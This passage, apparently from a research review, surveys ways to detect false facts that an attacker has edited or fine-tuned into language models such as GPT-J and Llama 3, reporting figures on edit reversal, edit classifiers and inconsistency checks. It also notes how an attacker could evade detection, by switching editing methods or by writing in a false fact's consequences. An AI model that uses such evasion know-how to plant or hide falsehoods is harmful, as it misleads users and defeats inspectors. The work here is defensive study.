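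Removing an edit is easier than restoring the correct answer. After the reversal, Llama 3 gave neither its original answer nor the one inserted by the edit for about 13% of the facts. Some of these answers are new errors. The unedited model completed a prompt about the citizenship of the singer Doug Paisley with "Canada", but after the reversal it answered "the United States". A different answer can also be harmless. GPT-2 XL called David Beckham a "soccer player" before the edit and a "footballer" after the reversal.

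The large pieces also contain information the unedited model used, so removing them could damage other facts. Youssef and colleagues checked for this with six general tests, including MMLU, and found that the reversed Llama 3 did about as well as the edited one. This suggests that the reversal did little harm to general ability, but such tests are poor at detecting damage to particular facts. A neighborhood test comparing the reversed model with the unedited one would be more informative.

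The same procedure may help reveal whether a matrix contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces from edited and unedited matrices and had the models continue 100 passages from Wikipedia. The continuations varied more with edited matrices. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

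This test needs no list of suspicious facts, which is a big advantage. But these are differences between averages. To judge a single model, an inspector would need to know how often the test flags an unedited matrix and what counts as normal for that kind of model.

### With outputs or activations

A classifier can also detect edited facts from how the model answers. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained one to label each fact as edited or unedited, using the model's final hidden state and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities on a reworded prompt. The training set had only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

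The scores below are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were really edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged). The last column gives the results when the classifier trained on zsRE edits and then had to find CounterFact edits in an instruction-tuned version of the model:

| Editor, on GPT-J | zsRE | CounterFact | CounterFact, after training on zsRE |
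| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 89.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 76.8 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | – |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 25.9 |

As a control, a classifier trained on the same facts in unedited GPT-J scored 48.0 on zsRE and 46.2 on CounterFact, so the classifier in the other tests was detecting traces of the edits. ROME edits are the easiest to detect, probably because the edited model gives the new object with such high confidence. MALMEN, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes, has a subtler effect on the probabilities. In the last kind of test, the classifier scored only 6.8 on MALMEN edits to GPT-2 XL.

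The classifier has to learn from known edits, but the inspector may not know which method an attacker used. *Has this Fact been Edited?* trained and tested each classifier on edits made with the same method and left transfer between methods to future work. In a preliminary analysis, Mao and colleagues found that such classifiers do not generalize well to unfamiliar editing methods. An attacker could therefore evade a classifier trained on ROME edits by using a different method.

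Scanning a whole model this way is also harder than doing well on the tests, which contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of edited facts and wrongly flags 10% of unedited ones. On a balanced test, its F1 score is 90. On a million facts, 30 of them edited, it would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag about 100,000. The classifier is much more useful for checking an answer that someone already has reason to doubt.

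Li and colleagues tried to separate malicious edits from benign ones. Their classifiers sorted facts into misinformation, bias, offensive statements, harmful instructions, ordinary updates and unedited facts, and averaged an F1 of 0.745 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across 92 experiments. They consider an error rate of about 25% too high for safety.

The classifiers' performance seems to come partly from the content of the text rather than from traces of editing. With one of the editors on Qwen2.5, a classifier given only the question and answer scored 0.821, while two that also received the model's probabilities scored 0.817 and 0.809. An offensive statement looks different from an update about a new president whether or not anyone edited the model, but a false drug dose looks much like a true one. These averages may therefore be a poor guide to how well the classifiers detect the most worrying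 falsehoods.

Detection can work with very limited access. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) studied edits that an attacker makes by adding text to the user's prompt. A simple classifier that used only the ten highest next-token probabilities had an F1 above 80% on all three models tested. But an inspector who can see the whole prompt doesn't need a classifier to find the added text.

### Could inconsistency reveal tampering?

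Weight edits can leave related facts unchanged, so contradictions in a model's answers might reveal an edit. For example, a model might name one person as prime minister but, when asked who the prime minister's wife is, name the wife of a different prime minister. An inspector could look for such contradictions by asking groups of related questions, without needing an answer key, the original model or examples from the attacker's editing method. The detection studies above did not test this, so the case for it is an inference from experiments with known edits.

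Those experiments show a lot of inconsistency. In Mao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B edited with ROME produced every inserted fact when asked directly, but answered only 21.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

Inconsistent answers are weak evidence of an edit because unedited models give them too. Before any edits, GPT-J failed 56.6% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, even though it answered correctly when asked about each fact separately. After ROME edits, it failed 92.4%. If these rates applied to an inspection, one failure would multiply the odds of an edit by 92.4/56.6, or about 1.6, which would raise a 10% probability to only about 15%.

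Several failures about the same fact would be stronger evidence of an edit than one, but multiplying the odds for each failure would overstate that evidence, because one gap in a model's knowledge can cause many failures. More capable models may contradict themselves less often without an edit, which would make each contradiction stronger evidence of one. They may also apply an edit to more of the facts that follow from it, which would remove some of the contradictions. It is unknown which effect is larger.

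Contradictions between the answers a model generates and the answers it judges to be true are also hard to interpret. Edited Qwen2.5 rejected most of the CounterFact statements that it would generate itself. To use this as a sign of tampering, an inspector would need to know how often an unedited model does the same, and the experiment didn't measure that.

A more distinctive sign might be a model repeating one answer to questions it doesn't fit. Edited models often give the new object in answer to other questions about the subject. If a model answers "New York" when asked for the Eiffel Tower's location, color and designer, ordinary ignorance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a failed multi-hop question. An inspector could notice the repetition without knowing the new object in advance, but would still need to choose the right subject. Nobody has measured how often unedited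 models repeat answers this way, and the sign should be weaker with editors that better protect other facts about the subject.

An attacker could also reduce the inconsistency by writing the consequences of a false fact into the model, as some editing methods already do to handle ripple effects. The choice of false fact may matter too. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B scored 45.6% on multi-hop questions about real-world updates and 21.0% on those about counterfactual updates. Mao and colleagues suggest that changes are easier to edit into models when they resemble plausible real-world developments. But the real-world questions also have shorter chains, which probably explains part of the gap.

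Falsehoods implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning are harder to find because they can leave few contradictions. A lack of contradictions is therefore weak evidence that a model has no implanted falsehoods. Comparing the model's weights with the original weights would still show that someone had trained it further, but there is no reason to expect the low-rank pattern that identifies a ROME edit.

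For such facts, the inspector may have to rely on outside sources. Han and colleagues suggest checking a medical model's answers against a database such as PubMed as people use the model. This can catch a false answer regardless of how it got into the model, and it avoids the sampling problem because it checks answers to the questions users ask. The check depends on the quality of the source and the search, and Han and colleagues warn that search results can vary with the wording of the query and that the retrieved information may be outdated or biased.
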